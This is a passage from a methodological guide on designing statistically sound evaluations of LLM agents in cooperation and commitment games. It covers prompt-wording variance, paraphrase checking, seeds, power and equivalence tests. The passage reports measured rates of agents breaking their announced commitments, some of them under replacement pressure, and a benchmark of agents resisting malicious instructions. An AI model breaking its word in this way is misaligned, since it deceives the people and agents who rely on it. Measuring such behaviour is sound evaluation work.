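The same study also measured these shifts when each model played against four fixed strategies: copying the opponent's last move, choosing at random, always cooperating, and always defecting. For each strategy, the researchers calculated the absolute change in cooperation between two persona formats, then averaged the four results. The table compares this average with the shift when two copies of the model played each other.

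| Comparison | Opponent | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences and bullets | Fixed strategies | 27.1 | 31.5 | 7.0 | 10.1 |
| | Copy of itself | 75.2 | 77.7 | 35.7 | 1.3 |
| Sentences and table | Fixed strategies | 58.9 | 42.9 | 7.4 | 5.5 |
| | Copy of itself | 1.2 | 14.3 | 36.0 | 7.7 |

Interaction amplified the effect of changing the persona from sentences to bullets in three model families and reduced it in DeepSeek. The result also depends on which formats are compared. When the persona changed from sentences to a table, interaction nearly eliminated the effect for GPT-5.2 and cut it by two-thirds for Claude. A likely reason is that two agents that both start by cooperating keep rewarding each other, so a weaker tendency to cooperate never shows. An opponent that defects or plays at random would expose that weaker tendency.

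An evaluator therefore can't assume that results from testing wordings on one agent with scripted partners will hold for a group. GPT-5.2 would seem unaffected by the table format in games against itself, but could still behave very differently with an uncooperative partner.

### Two rewordings of the collective-risk game

Huynh and colleagues test paraphrasing more cleanly. They rewrote their whole prompt twice, once in a fairly conversational style and once in a formal one ("The admissible sums are 0, 2, 4, and no others"). Both versions keep every rule, the final instruction, and two hints that an equal split means contributing 2 units per round. Each entry in the table is the average contribution per player, out of 40 units, across 20 games.

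| Model | Original | Original, rerun | Conversational | Formal | Original without the hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 35.6 | 31.8 | 20.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 18.5 | 19.4 | 18.0 | 34.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 20.9 | 21.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

Four models hardly reacted to either rewording. The formal rewording caused the large drop in Grok's contribution described earlier (95% interval for the drop: 12.3 to 16.5 units). The formal prompt changes nearly every sentence, so the data can't show which phrase was responsible, but an evaluator can estimate the error without knowing this.

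To estimate σ_w, take the variance of the wording means and subtract the part that comes from having few games:

σ_w² ≈ variance of the wording means − σ_g² ÷ *G*.

Grok's three wording means have a standard deviation of 7.6 units. The published intervals imply that sampling 20 games per wording adds an error of only about 1 unit to each mean, so correcting for it lowers the estimate of σ_w only slightly, to about 7.5. Three wordings are far too few to estimate σ_w precisely. If the true means are normally distributed, its 95% interval runs from about 4 units to past the top of the 40-unit scale. A t-based interval for Grok's average over all wordings would be 29 ± 19 units, even with 60 games across the three wordings.

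Prompt wording can affect comparisons between models even when every model gets the same prompt, because its effect cancels only if it is equal for all of them. Grok contributed 15.1 units more than Gemini under the original prompt, 11.8 more under the conversational one and 0.6 more under the formal one. In a comparison, σ_w is the standard deviation of this gap across wordings. The same applies when comparing two conditions for one model, such as playing with and without a deadline.

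Prompt wording can also change behaviour while the average stays nearly the same. Qwen's average contribution stayed between 18.0 and 19.4 units, but the share of its players that gave nothing in the last round was 97% under the original prompt, 57% under the conversational one and 100% under the formal one. A commitment study should therefore check each outcome across wordings, not just the overall break rate.

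Deleting the hints affected Qwen more than either paraphrase did. Its average contribution nearly doubled, and the share of its groups that reached the target rose from 0% in the rerun to 100%. This happened even though an agent can work out the equal split from the rest of the prompt, since 120 ÷ 6 players ÷ 10 rounds is 2. So a paraphrase should keep examples and reminders, even if they are logically redundant.

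A reworded prompt has to preserve the agent's stated goal. When there was no risk of losing money, Claude contributed 20.9 units under the original prompt and 18.0 under a more neutrally worded one. It contributed 0.3 units when an added paragraph stated that only its own final payoff mattered.

### Effects that only look like wording

A difference in results between two prompts may come from something else that changed along with the wording. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 games of a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, 2,000 in each of five languages. The prompts describe outcomes as penalties, and the agents are supposed to keep their total low. But the Arabic and Chinese versions, which the team took from an earlier project, phrase the goal as maximising a reward.

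This mistake could raise the cooperation rate in Arabic or Chinese. An agent that misunderstood the goal and tried to collect the largest numbers would always choose Option B, because it gives 10 instead of 6 against one move and 2 instead of 0 against the other. The study counts Option B as cooperation. Han and colleagues recognise the problem and treat the languages as "five distinct stimuli". Even with correct translations, all 2,000 games in each language would use the same text. Separating the effect of a language from that of one translator's choices would require several independent translations into each language.

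Changes over time can also look like effects of wording. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave agents a folder of files from a simulated public service and very open-ended instructions such as "Do what you want." They then tested two rewordings of each of two such instructions on two models, in four scenarios with ten runs each. In the local government scenario, Llama-3.1-8B produced a document or set itself a task in 53% of runs under the original prompt, and in 80% and 100% under the two rewordings.

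The difference may not be an effect of wording. When the researchers later reran the original prompt with the same 15 seeds, Llama's rate was 100%, up from 53%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time in a given model, or about 6% of the time in at least one of the ten models they repeated. Either the provider changed something or the first result was unlucky, and in both cases the 53% is a poor baseline for judging the rewordings.

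Comparing two rewordings with each other avoids the doubtful baseline. Llama produced something in 17 of 40 runs over the four scenarios with "No task has been assigned to you", and in 32 of 40 with "There is currently no task for you to complete". The second wording had the higher count in every scenario. This is better evidence that wording matters, provided the runs took place at about the same time. The word "currently" may imply that a task will come later, so these two sentences are not perfect paraphrases either.

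Rewording the prompt changed the kind of output much less than it changed the rate. Llama's files contained only generic filler under every rewording, and Qwen2.5-7B never wrote filler. A claim about what a model typically does may therefore hold under a new wording even if the exact percentage changes. Huynh and colleagues' result for Grok is more secure than the Llama result because their rerun of the original prompt gave almost the same result.

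### Measured prompt variance in ordinary tests

Studies of question-and-answer tests seem to disagree about how much wording matters. Messing gave models four versions of the prompt for MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%, and all the terms involving prompts together made up 2.7% of the variance of the estimated score. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompt changes that preserve meaning account for up to half of the variance in a model's performance.

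The two figures measure different things. Romanou and colleagues look at whether a model gets the same question right under different versions of the prompt, and split the variance of single answers into

variance between questions + average variance across versions of the same question.

If a rewording makes a model answer one more question correctly but miss another it had answered correctly before, the second term increases but the average score stays the same. The researchers ran each version only once, so the second term also includes ordinary run-to-run randomness, and they describe that term as an upper bound. Besides paraphrases, their versions include typos, extra spaces and stray symbols. Paraphrases were among the mildest changes for most models, lowering Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 0.4 points. GPT-5 was an exception, with a drop of 5.7 points.

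Messing's model separates a shift that a wording causes on all questions from a shift that is specific to one question. If their variances are σ_all² and σ_specific², then with *N* questions and *W* wordings,

variance due to wording = σ_all² ÷ *W* + σ_specific² ÷ (*NW*).

If the general shift has a standard deviation of 1 point and the specific shift has one of 20 points, a single wording adds an error of about 1.2 points on a test with 1,000 questions, because most of the specific shifts cancel out. A condition in a commitment study has one set of rules, so *N* is 1 and the error is about 20 points. The low figure from MMLU therefore doesn't show that the error is small in games, even if models are no more sensitive to wording in games than on exams.

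Messing also examined AILuminate, a safety test in which other models judge the answers. Wording alone accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, but this was the wording of the judges' instructions, not of the prompts for the models that wrote the answers. Most of the variance came from the choice of judge. Shi and colleagues' break rate does not use model judges.

The exam data confirm that the error has a floor. Messing compared ways of allocating a fixed number of model calls on MMLU. With one prompt, the error stopped falling once the design had used every available question. A design that then added more prompts had about half the error of the one-prompt design at larger numbers of calls.

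### Writing and checking paraphrases

Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o to paraphrase questions in three ways, by changing the vocabulary, changing the sentence structure, or rewriting the question freely. They counted a version as equivalent if the correct answer stayed the same and no necessary information was missing. GPT-4o also judged samples of all the changes, and three experts checked the ones most likely to damage the meaning, such as typos and deleted words. The versions kept all the crucial information in 99.8% of the judged cases.

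A game has no correct answer, so the test of equivalence has to be stricter. Before writing any paraphrases, the evaluator can list what must stay constant:

- the available actions, all payoffs and the number of rounds;
- who speaks when, and who sees each announcement and action;
- the agent's goal, and how strongly the prompt states it;
- whether an announcement is binding, or whether the prompt leaves this open;
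- examples, hints and the required answer format.

It helps to have several people and more than one model write the prompt versions. Romanou and colleagues warn that a model paraphrasing a prompt may standardise its language, making it easier to follow. Paraphrases from a single model may also resemble each other more than prompts by different researchers would, which would make the estimate of σ_w too small.

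Someone who has not seen the original can then read each version and write down the rules, the payoffs and the agent's goal. If two readers write down different goals, the versions are not paraphrases. This check might have caught the competitive bullet point in the Prisoner's Dilemma persona, and probably would have caught the Arabic and Chinese goal sentences. A model can do a first pass, preferably a different model from the one that wrote the paraphrases.

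Asking the tested agents about the rules is also worthwhile, but it is a weak check. Huynh and colleagues asked 3,600 such questions when they reran their original prompt, and the models answered every one correctly, but the answers were all numbers printed in the prompt. In a commitment game, it would be more revealing to ask the agent whether it is allowed to depart from its announcement and what it is trying to maximise.

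The evaluator should choose all the wordings before looking at any break rates. Dropping a wording later because its result looks odd would remove the variation that σ_w is supposed to measure. As with other conditions, the wordings and a repeat of the original should run in random order.

Each prompt version also needs its own count of unreadable replies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma study with the three personas, the program recorded a defection whenever it could not read an action after one retry. A prompt that produced more badly formatted replies would therefore have seemed to make agents less cooperative. Among Huynh and colleagues' 187,000 decisions, only two lacked the required answer line, both from Grok under the conversational rewording. That is too few to matter, but a commitment study that fills in a default action for unreadable replies could count formatting errors as broken promises.

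## How many games, seeds and wordings are needed

Before running any games, an evaluator can calculate the smallest difference a design will detect. The calculation depends mainly on the standard deviation between games. If a claim extends beyond one prompt, the calculation also needs an estimate of how much results vary with wording.

### Comparing two conditions

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether competitive pressure, such as a warning that the operator will replace the lowest earner, raises the break rate. The evaluator plays *G* games with the warning and *G* without it, takes the break rate in each game, and compares the two averages. If the game means have a standard deviation of σ_g in both conditions, then

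standard error of the difference = σ_g × √(2 ÷ *G*).

The usual test counts a difference as significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Over many repeats of the study, the estimates would scatter around the true difference δ, and 80% of them would lie above δ minus 0.84 standard errors. For 80% power, that point has to sit at 1.96 standard errors, so δ must equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. This gives

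minimum detectable effect = 2.80 × σ_g × √(2 ÷ *G*)

games per condition = 15.7 × σ_g² ÷ δ².

Earlier examples used a σ_g of 20 points. A plan should err on the high side, so the examples from here on use 25. With 20 games per condition, the minimum detectable effect is 22 points. Detecting a 10-point difference takes about 98 games per condition.

| True difference | σ_g = 15 points | σ_g = 20 points | σ_g = 25 points | σ_g = 50 points |
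|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 141 games | 251 games | 392 games | 1,570 games |
| 10 points | 35 games | 63 games | 98 games | 392 games |
| 20 points | 9 games | 16 games | 25 games | 98 games |

The last column shows the worst case. A break rate lies between 0% and 100%, so σ_g cannot exceed 50 points, and it reaches 50 only if agents break every promise in half of the games and none in the other half. About 392 games per condition are therefore enough to detect a 10-point difference, whatever σ_g is. The formula uses the normal distribution, and a t-test needs one or two more games per condition.

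If game means vary more in one condition than in the other, σ_A² + σ_B² replaces 2σ_g². Unequal variances are common because game means have little room to vary when agents almost never break a promise.

A test with 80% power misses a real effect one time in five. Raising power to 90% takes about 131 games per condition instead of 98, and 95% takes about 162. The increase from 80% to 95% is proportionally about the same for coding agents, where *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* gives 9 runs for 80% power and 15 for 95%. Testing several hypotheses also requires more games. With ten comparisons and a Bonferroni correction, each comparison has to pass at the 0.5% level, which takes about 166 games per condition for 80% power.

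### Testing whether one factor changes the effect of another

Extended reasoning, which lets a model write a long chain of thought before it answers, might make agents more or less sensitive to pressure. Testing this takes four cells, with and without pressure and with reasoning on and off. The quantity of interest is

(pressure effect with reasoning on) − (pressure effect with reasoning off).

Statisticians call this difference between two differences an interaction. It combines four averages, each with variance σ_g² ÷ *G*, so its variance is 4σ_g² ÷ *G*, twice that of a simple comparison. Detecting a 10-point interaction therefore takes about 196 games in each of the four cells, or 785 in total, while detecting a 10-point pressure effect takes 196 in total. With 20 games per cell, the minimum detectable interaction is 31 points.

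Interactions are often smaller than the effects they modify. If pressure raises the break rate by 10 points on average and reasoning changes that effect by 5 points, detecting the change takes about 785 games per cell, or 3,140 in total. That is 16 times as many games as detecting the average pressure effect takes.

To claim an interaction between pressure and reasoning, a study has to test the difference between the pressure effects with reasoning on and off. It isn't enough that one effect is significant and the other is not. For example, with 20 games per cell, pressure might add 20 points with reasoning off and 12 with it on. Each effect has a standard error of 7.9 points, so only the first is significant. But the two effects differ by 8 points, with a standard error of 11.2, which is no evidence that reasoning changes the effect of pressure.

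An interaction can also depend on the scale. If pressure raises the break rate from 10% to 20% with reasoning off and from 40% to 60% with it on, the effect is 10 percentage points larger with reasoning on. But the odds of a break rise by a factor of 2.25 in both cases, so a mixed model on the log-odds scale would find no interaction. Percentage points are usually the better scale for an operator who cares about the number of broken promises, but the evaluator has to choose the scale before seeing which one shows an interaction.

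### Dividing games between wordings

The variance formula from the last section also shows how to allocate a fixed number of games when the claim is about prompts in general. Assume 100 games in one condition, a standard deviation between wordings (σ_w) of 10 points and a σ_g of 25 points.

| Wordings | Games per wording | Standard error | 95% margin using t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10.3 points | cannot be estimated |
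| 2 | 50 | 7.5 points | ±95 points |
| 5 | 20 | 5.1 points | ±14 points |
| 10 | 10 | 4.0 points | ±9 points |
| 20 | 5 | 3.4 points | ±7 points |
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 points | ±5 points |

Most of the improvement comes from the first ten wordings. The margin of error shrinks faster than the standard error because the t multiplier, which is 12.7 with two wordings, also falls as wordings are added.

One game per wording gives the smallest error if wordings are free, although it leaves no way to tell variation between wordings from variation between games. But someone has to write and check each wording. If a wording costs *c_w* and a game costs *c_g*, the cheapest design for a given precision uses

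games per wording = (σ_g ÷ σ_w) × √(*c_w* ÷ *c_g*).

If checking a wording costs $20 of someone's time and a game costs $0.67, that comes to about 14 games per wording.

### Using the same wordings in both conditions

In a comparison, an evaluator can play both conditions under every wording and take the difference within each one. Whatever a wording does equally to both conditions then cancels, so only variation in the effect itself still matters. If τ is the standard deviation of the true effect across wordings, and each of *W* wordings gets *G* games in each condition, then

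variance of the estimated effect = τ² ÷ *W* + 2σ_g² ÷ (*WG*).

τ depends on how closely a wording's influence in one condition matches its influence in the other. If the correlation between the two is *r*, then τ² = 2σ_w²(1 − *r*). With an assumed *r* of 0.8 and a σ_w of 10 points, τ is 6.3 points. For 100 games per condition, the standard errors are:

| Design | Same wordings in both conditions | Different wordings in each condition |
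|---|---|---|
| 1 wording per condition | 7.2 points | 14.6 points |
| 10 wordings per condition | 4.1 points | 5.7 points |

Sharing wordings across conditions takes no extra effort, but it is still better to use several, because a single shared wording gives a larger error than a separate set of ten wordings for each condition.

The correlation can also be much lower than 0.8. For GPT-5.2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the effect of the table format depended heavily on the partner, so an evaluator comparing the model's play against a copy of itself with its play against fixed strategies could have got very different answers from the sentence and table formats.

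Miller derives the same formula for question-and-answer tests, with questions in place of wordings and repeated answers in place of games. In one example, a test with 198 questions can detect a difference between two models as small as 13.2 points if each model answers each question once, and 7.5 points if each answers ten times. Even with unlimited answers, the smallest detectable difference would be about 6.6 points. In another example, which assumes no randomness in the answers, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions.

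### Why longer games seldom help

Longer games barely increase the effective sample size, as shown earlier, so they also add little power. At a break rate of 50%, a σ_g of 25 points with 50 decisions per game implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.23. If that correlation stays the same at other lengths, the number of games needed to detect a 10-point difference is:

| Rounds per game | Games per condition | Rounds per condition |
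|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 152 |
| 5 | 104 | 520 |
| 10 | 98 | 980 |
| 100 | 93 | 9,300 |

Playing ten times as many rounds per game reduces the number of games needed by five. Halving the length of each game requires six more games but nearly halves the total number of rounds, so shorter games may be better for a study on a tight budget.

But the length of a game also determines what the study measures. A one-round Diner's Dilemma, for example, would not show Claude's shift to honesty after the first round. Games should be as long as the claim requires. Extra rounds are worth running when the claim is about late behaviour, or when each game yields only a few decisions.

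### How many seeds other games needed

Few published studies measure how many replays a game between language models needs. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) does so for ten open-weight models playing five two-player games. The researchers ran each pairing with 300 seeds and scored the players on their payoffs, not on whether they kept commitments.

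They then checked how many seeds were needed to rank the models correctly. For each pair of models, they repeatedly drew smaller samples from the 300 seeds and counted how often the pair came out in the same order as in the full set. In Cournot Duopoly, where two firms each choose how much to produce, 20 seeds gave the same order 95% of the time. Colonel Blotto, where players divide a budget between battlefields, needed 200 seeds to reach the same rate.

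Cournot Duopoly was by far the noisiest of the five games relative to its average score, and Colonel Blotto was the least noisy. Cournot still needed fewer seeds than Blotto because the differences between models mattered more than the noise. Average scores ranged from 7.8 to 48.9 out of 100 in Cournot, but only from 48.5 to 50.6 in Blotto, where nearly every model spread its budget evenly. When ranking models that play almost identically would take hundreds of seeds, an evaluator may be better off just reporting the similarity.

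The 95% figures are also somewhat too high, because the smaller samples come from the same 300 seeds used to determine the "right" order. A sample of 200 shares much of its data with the full set it is compared against.

The second analysis applies Miller's formula but replaces questions with the eight opponents that any two models share. In the games where the study could detect differences, the share of model pairs with a detectable difference stopped rising at around 150 seeds. In some games, even 300 seeds were not enough to separate the models convincingly. This is partly because extra seeds do not reduce the variation between opponents. If one model's lead over another had a standard deviation of 10 points across opponents, the researchers would need more than eight opponents to detect a lead smaller than about 10 points, however many seeds they ran.

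All of these figures come from single-round games, in which each seed produced one move per player, with no announcements, history, retaliation or trust notes. A ten-round game with five agents averages the results of 50 decisions, which could make it less noisy than a single move, but an early accident can also affect every later round. Mammadli and colleagues caution that their noise analysis does not apply to the part of their study in which a program learns over 300 rounds which model to play. These figures therefore don't establish 20, 150 or 200 as the right number of games for a commitment study. The method does carry over, as does the finding that the number of games needed can differ tenfold between sets of rules.

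### Paired seeds

A seed can also serve as the shared element in a comparison. The evaluator runs both conditions with the same seed, takes the difference, and repeats this with other seeds. If the results in the two conditions have a correlation of *r* across seeds, and their variances are equal, pairing multiplies the variance of the estimated difference by 1 − *r*. In other words,

effective number of runs = actual number of runs ÷ (1 − *r*).

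Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested this on a simulated economy with 100 households, comparing tax policies with and without a universal basic income. Over 22 shared seeds, the correlations between paired runs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. Even at 0.68, the 44 runs gave about as much precision as 138 unpaired runs. With one training goal, the basic income lowered a standard measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The paired 95% interval was −0.052 to −0.027, while an analysis that ignored the pairing gave −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

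The simulator is close to an ideal case because one seed controls all its randomness, including how the simulated government learns its policy. Sharma suggests that a given seed tends to produce the same broad kind of tax policy with or without the basic income, so differences between seeds cancel when the two runs are compared. The experiment uses no language models.

When commitment games run on a hosted service, sharing a seed between them usually doesn't fix what the models write. Adding a warning to the prompt also changes the token probabilities, so even identical random draws would soon produce different conversations. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) reports that sharing the random draws between models can reduce the number of samples needed to compare them on benchmarks. This method requires control over the decoder, and a benchmark answer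 is much shorter than a game with 200 outputs that feed into one another.

The correlation in a commitment study may therefore be close to zero, and it is hard to measure. If 20 pairs of games show a correlation of 0.3, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.66. A sensible plan is to pair the seeds but assume *r* = 0 when choosing the number of games. Pairing loses almost no power if the correlation is zero, though it is worse than using separate seeds if the correlation is negative.

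Pairing makes the estimated difference between two conditions more precise but their estimated average less precise, because a lucky seed shifts both conditions in the same direction. In an extreme example, all 3,950 games in the collective-risk study shared ten lottery draws. A study should share seeds only between conditions it compares directly.

### One seed for a whole run

Using a single seed for a whole batch of tests can make supposedly independent cases depend on each other. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) found this in a 400-case benchmark of whether agents resist malicious instructions. The benchmark's software stored each agent's tools in an unordered collection, so a Python seed determined the order in which the agent saw them. On a server set up to give repeatable output, rerunning with the same seed changed nothing, but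 changing the seed altered 14.2% of one agent's results on average.

One seed reorders the tools in all 400 cases at once, so the cases did not vary independently. If they had, these changes would mostly have cancelled in the overall score. Across seven agents, the variance of the score averaged 1.7 times what independence predicts, and a ratio that high would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. When the researchers gave each case its own shuffle, calculated from a recorded random key and the case's identity, the ratio fell to 0.9.

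The 1.7 acts like a design effect, and it can't be detected from the results of a single run. The same thing could happen in a commitment study if one seed set the speaking order for all 20 games in a condition. To prevent this, the program can calculate a separate seed for each game from a master key and the game's number. Using the same seeds in both conditions also provides whatever benefit pairing offers.

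Bounite and Iklassov used matched keys to test whether a small effect was real. In two single-seed comparisons, one defence appeared to lower the attack success rate by 4.5 and 1.8 points. They then ran the agent with and without the defence under the same eight new keys. The rate was lower with the defence under every key, by 4.8 points on average, with a corrected p-value of 0.016. They recommend at least eight keys for small effects. With five keys, their test could not reach the 5% level, for the same reason that the wild bootstrap cannot with five games.

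They also measured power by adding artificial effects to real data. With six runs per condition, their test detected a 3-point effect in all 2,000 trials, while a standard test on one run per condition detected it in 29.5%. Much of this gain comes from having six times as much data, and all the trials reused the same twelve runs.

### Many thin conditions or a few thick ones

Shi and colleagues estimate that their 2,520 games cost about $1,685, or $0.67 per game. Their figures imply that a game between five agents costs about $1.34 with Claude, $0.63 with GPT and $0.04 with Llama. They estimated token counts from the prompt templates, so models that write long hidden reasoning would cost more.

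The same 2,520 games could have gone to fewer conditions:

| Conditions | Games per condition | Minimum detectable difference between two conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 126 | 20 | 22 points |
| 25 | 100 | 10 points |
| 12 | 210 | 7 points |
| 6 | 420 | 5 points |
| 2 | 1,260 | 3 points |

Shi and colleagues chose the first row, which suits a survey. Llama's break rates in the Tragedy of the Commons and El Farol differ so much that 20 games each are plenty to tell them apart. Conditions with few games each can also be pooled to detect smaller differences. The design includes 36 conditions in which a single minority agent announces first and 36 matching ones in which it announces last. Pooling these gives 720 games per position, which could reveal a difference of about 4 points in the group's average break rate, provided the claim covers only those 36 combinations.

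Conditions with few games each give much weaker evidence for claims about one particular combination, such as how often GPT agents break their word when a single Llama agent joins them. The 126 conditions also form 7,875 pairs. If no two conditions truly differed, about 394 pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level.

Many studies have even fewer replays. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) uses five seeds per condition by default and 24 for one measure. A commitment study with five games per condition and a σ_g of 25 points could reliably detect only differences of about 50 points or larger.

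Raising all 126 conditions to 98 games each would take 12,348 games, cost about $8,300, and run for roughly 6 to 20 days with the 10 to 20 parallel workers that Shi and colleagues assume. In a cheaper two-stage design, the evaluator could play 20 games in each of 60 conditions, pick the six most interesting, and play 220 new games in each, for the same total of 2,520. The final estimates should use only the new games, because the evaluator chose those six conditions partly for their extreme first results.

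### Planning a study

The evaluator first identifies the smallest difference that would change someone's decision and the range of prompts the claim should cover. The evaluator can then work through four steps.

1. Run a small pilot under several wordings in both conditions. Eight wordings with five games per condition make 80 games and cost about $54 at the average price above.
2. Estimate the variances, and allow for the pilot's own error. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the same advice for coding tests, which is to calculate the sample size from a pilot and then add a margin.
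3. Simulate the full study many times with those variances, run the planned test on each simulated data set, and count how often it finds the effect.
4. Choose the cheapest design that still has enough power when the variances are at the high end of the plausible range.

The margin in the second step can be large. If a pilot of 20 games in one condition gives a σ_g of 25 points, the 95% interval for the true value runs from about 19 to 37 points, assuming normally distributed game means. The number of games needed to detect a 10-point difference could then be from 57 to 209. The 80-game pilot narrows the interval for σ_g to about 21 to 30 points because it pools the variation within 16 groups of games.

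That pilot provides almost no information about τ, the variation of the effect across wordings. With five games per wording in each condition, random differences between games add about six times as much variance to each wording's estimated effect as a τ of 6.3 points does. The pilot's estimate of τ could easily be zero or 20 points. An evaluator should therefore try several values of τ in the simulation.

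Simulation is most useful when the formulas may be unreliable, for example when most games have no breaks or the analysis uses a mixed model. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), a study of how coding agents follow written instructions, used simulation to assess a design with 50 runs per condition. Power to detect a 15-point change was at least 98% for all four factors the study varied. For a 10-point change, power ranged from 70% to 99%, partly because factors with more levels need a harder test. A single sample-size formula would not have shown this variation. However, the simulation used the study's main set of runs, which gave far better variance estimates than a small pilot would.

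Simulating commitment games takes only a few lines of code. For each wording, the program draws a baseline break rate and a pressure effect. It then simulates games based on those values, keeping every break rate between 0% and 100%, and runs the planned test. With 2,000 simulated studies, an estimated power of 80% has a standard error of about 0.9 points.

In a simple case, a formula can stand in for the simulation. Take a true pressure effect of 10 points, a σ_g of 25 points, the same wordings in both conditions, and a t-test on one difference per wording. The total number of games needed for 80% power is:

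| Wordings | If τ is 6.3 points | If τ is 12 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | no number is enough | no number is enough |
| 10 | 420 | no number is enough |
| 20 | 280 | 600 |
| 40 | 240 | 320 |

Forty wordings with four games each per condition would cost about $214 and have enough power whether τ is 6.3 points or 12, a value the pilot cannot rule out. If τ is 12 points, 20 wordings would need 600 games, while 40 would need 320. If τ is 6.3 points, using 40 wordings instead of 20 saves only 40 games, or about $27, which would not pay for the work of checking 20 more paraphrases. An evaluator who cannot write and check 40 wordings could limit the claim to the exact prompt that a company will deploy, which needs only 98 games per condition.

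## What it takes to show that cooperation is robust

"Robust" means that behaviour stays nearly the same when something else changes. To be testable, a claim of robustness must specify the behaviour, the change, the largest shift in behaviour that counts as small, and the models and games it covers. For example, a complete claim might be that in the Diner's Dilemma, a warning that the operator will replace the lowest earner raises the break rate of five Claude Opus 4.6 agents by less than 10 percentage points, averaged over paraphrases of the prompt.

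A claim of robustness can be trivially true if it leaves out the details. GPT-5.2 already breaks 96.7% of its announcements in this game, so no warning could raise that rate by more than 3.3 percentage points. The test also has to measure the behaviour named in the claim, since a steady break rate would show that an agent's honesty is robust, not its cooperation.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

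Suppose an evaluator plays 20 games with the warning and 20 without, the standard deviation between games is 25 points, and the two break rates are equal. The 95% interval for the effect of the warning still runs from −16 to +16 points. With five games per condition, it would run from −36 to +36. If a non-significant result counted as evidence of robustness, an evaluator could show robustness most easily by collecting very little data.

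Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real differences even harder to detect. If the test of the warning is one of 18 comparisons and the evaluator applies the Bonferroni correction, even an observed difference of 25 points is not significant with 20 games per condition.

Research on people also often makes the mistake of treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

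Requiring high power doesn't fix the problem. Researchers comparing two versions of a drug used to declare them equivalent if the difference was not significant and the test had an estimated 80% power to detect a difference that mattered. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, showed that drugs can fail this rule because the data are more precise. In his example, differences of up to 20 units are acceptable and the observed difference is 10. With a standard error of 6, the rule declares the drugs equivalent. With a standard error of 2, it doesn't, because the difference is significant, even though the data give much better evidence that the difference is below 20.

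The rule can also be too lenient. With 98 games per condition, a commitment study has 80% power to detect a 10-point effect. An observed increase of 6 points would not be significant, but its 95% interval would extend to 13 points.

### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the difference is at least as large as a chosen margin, and the data have to rule that out. The usual version, which Schuirmann compared with the older rule, consists of two one-sided tests:

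- one tests whether the true difference is above −margin;
- the other tests whether it is below +margin.

The evaluator can claim equivalence only if both tests are significant at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the two limits. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test uses 5% in one tail. In Schuirmann's example, this method gives sensible answers, showing equivalence with a standard error of 2 but not with 6.

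A difference can be both statistically significant and small enough to ignore. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean, tested whether 12 models did equally well in both languages, within a margin of 10 points. Four models had a significant gap, but none of these gaps was larger than 4.8 points, and all 12 models passed the equivalence test. A result can also be neither significant nor equivalent, which leaves the question unsettled. In the example with 20 games per condition, the observed difference was zero, but the 90% interval of ±13 points was too wide to establish equivalence within 10 points.

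If the true difference is zero, the sample size for 80% power is

games per condition = 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² × σ_g² ÷ margin² ≈ 17.1 × σ_g² ÷ margin².

The 1.645 comes from the one-sided 5% level. The 1.28 corresponds to a 10% chance of failing for each of the two tests, for a total of 20%, which leaves 80% power.

Often only a rise in the break rate matters. An operator worried about pressure, for example, doesn't mind if a warning makes agents more honest. A non-inferiority test checks only that the break rate does not rise by as much as the margin, and it needs fewer games than a test of both directions. The table assumes a σ_g of 25 points and 80% power.

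| Margin | Equivalence, true difference 0 | Equivalence, true difference 2 points | Non-inferiority, true difference 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 428 games per condition | 859 | 309 |
| 10 points | 107 | 126 | 77 |
| 20 points | 27 | 28 | 19 |

When the margin is narrow, a small real effect means the test needs much more data, because it has to distinguish a difference of 2 points from one of 5.

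These numbers apply to one prompt. If the claim covers paraphrases, the standard error has to include τ, the variation of the effect across wordings. Establishing equivalence within 10 points requires a standard error of about 3.4 points. If τ is 6.3 points, no number of games under a single wording is enough, but twenty wordings with eight games each per condition, or 320 games in total, would be enough.

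### Choosing a margin

The margin has to come from outside statistics. In drug testing, Schuirmann leaves the choice to experts in medicine, "not … the statistician!" In a commitment study, the evaluator can start from the harm a broken promise does. Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 commitments a day, and its staff could cope with 50 more broken ones than they handle now. The margin is then 5 percentage points. The evaluator has to set it before seeing the results, since almost any result would count as equivalent if the margin were wide enough.

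The same increase in percentage points can be trivial or serious, depending on the starting rate. An increase of 10 points would raise Claude's break rate of 26.7% by a little over a third, but it would multiply a break rate of 2% by six. For agents that rarely break their word, a margin of 1 or 2 points makes more sense, but it requires a much larger study.

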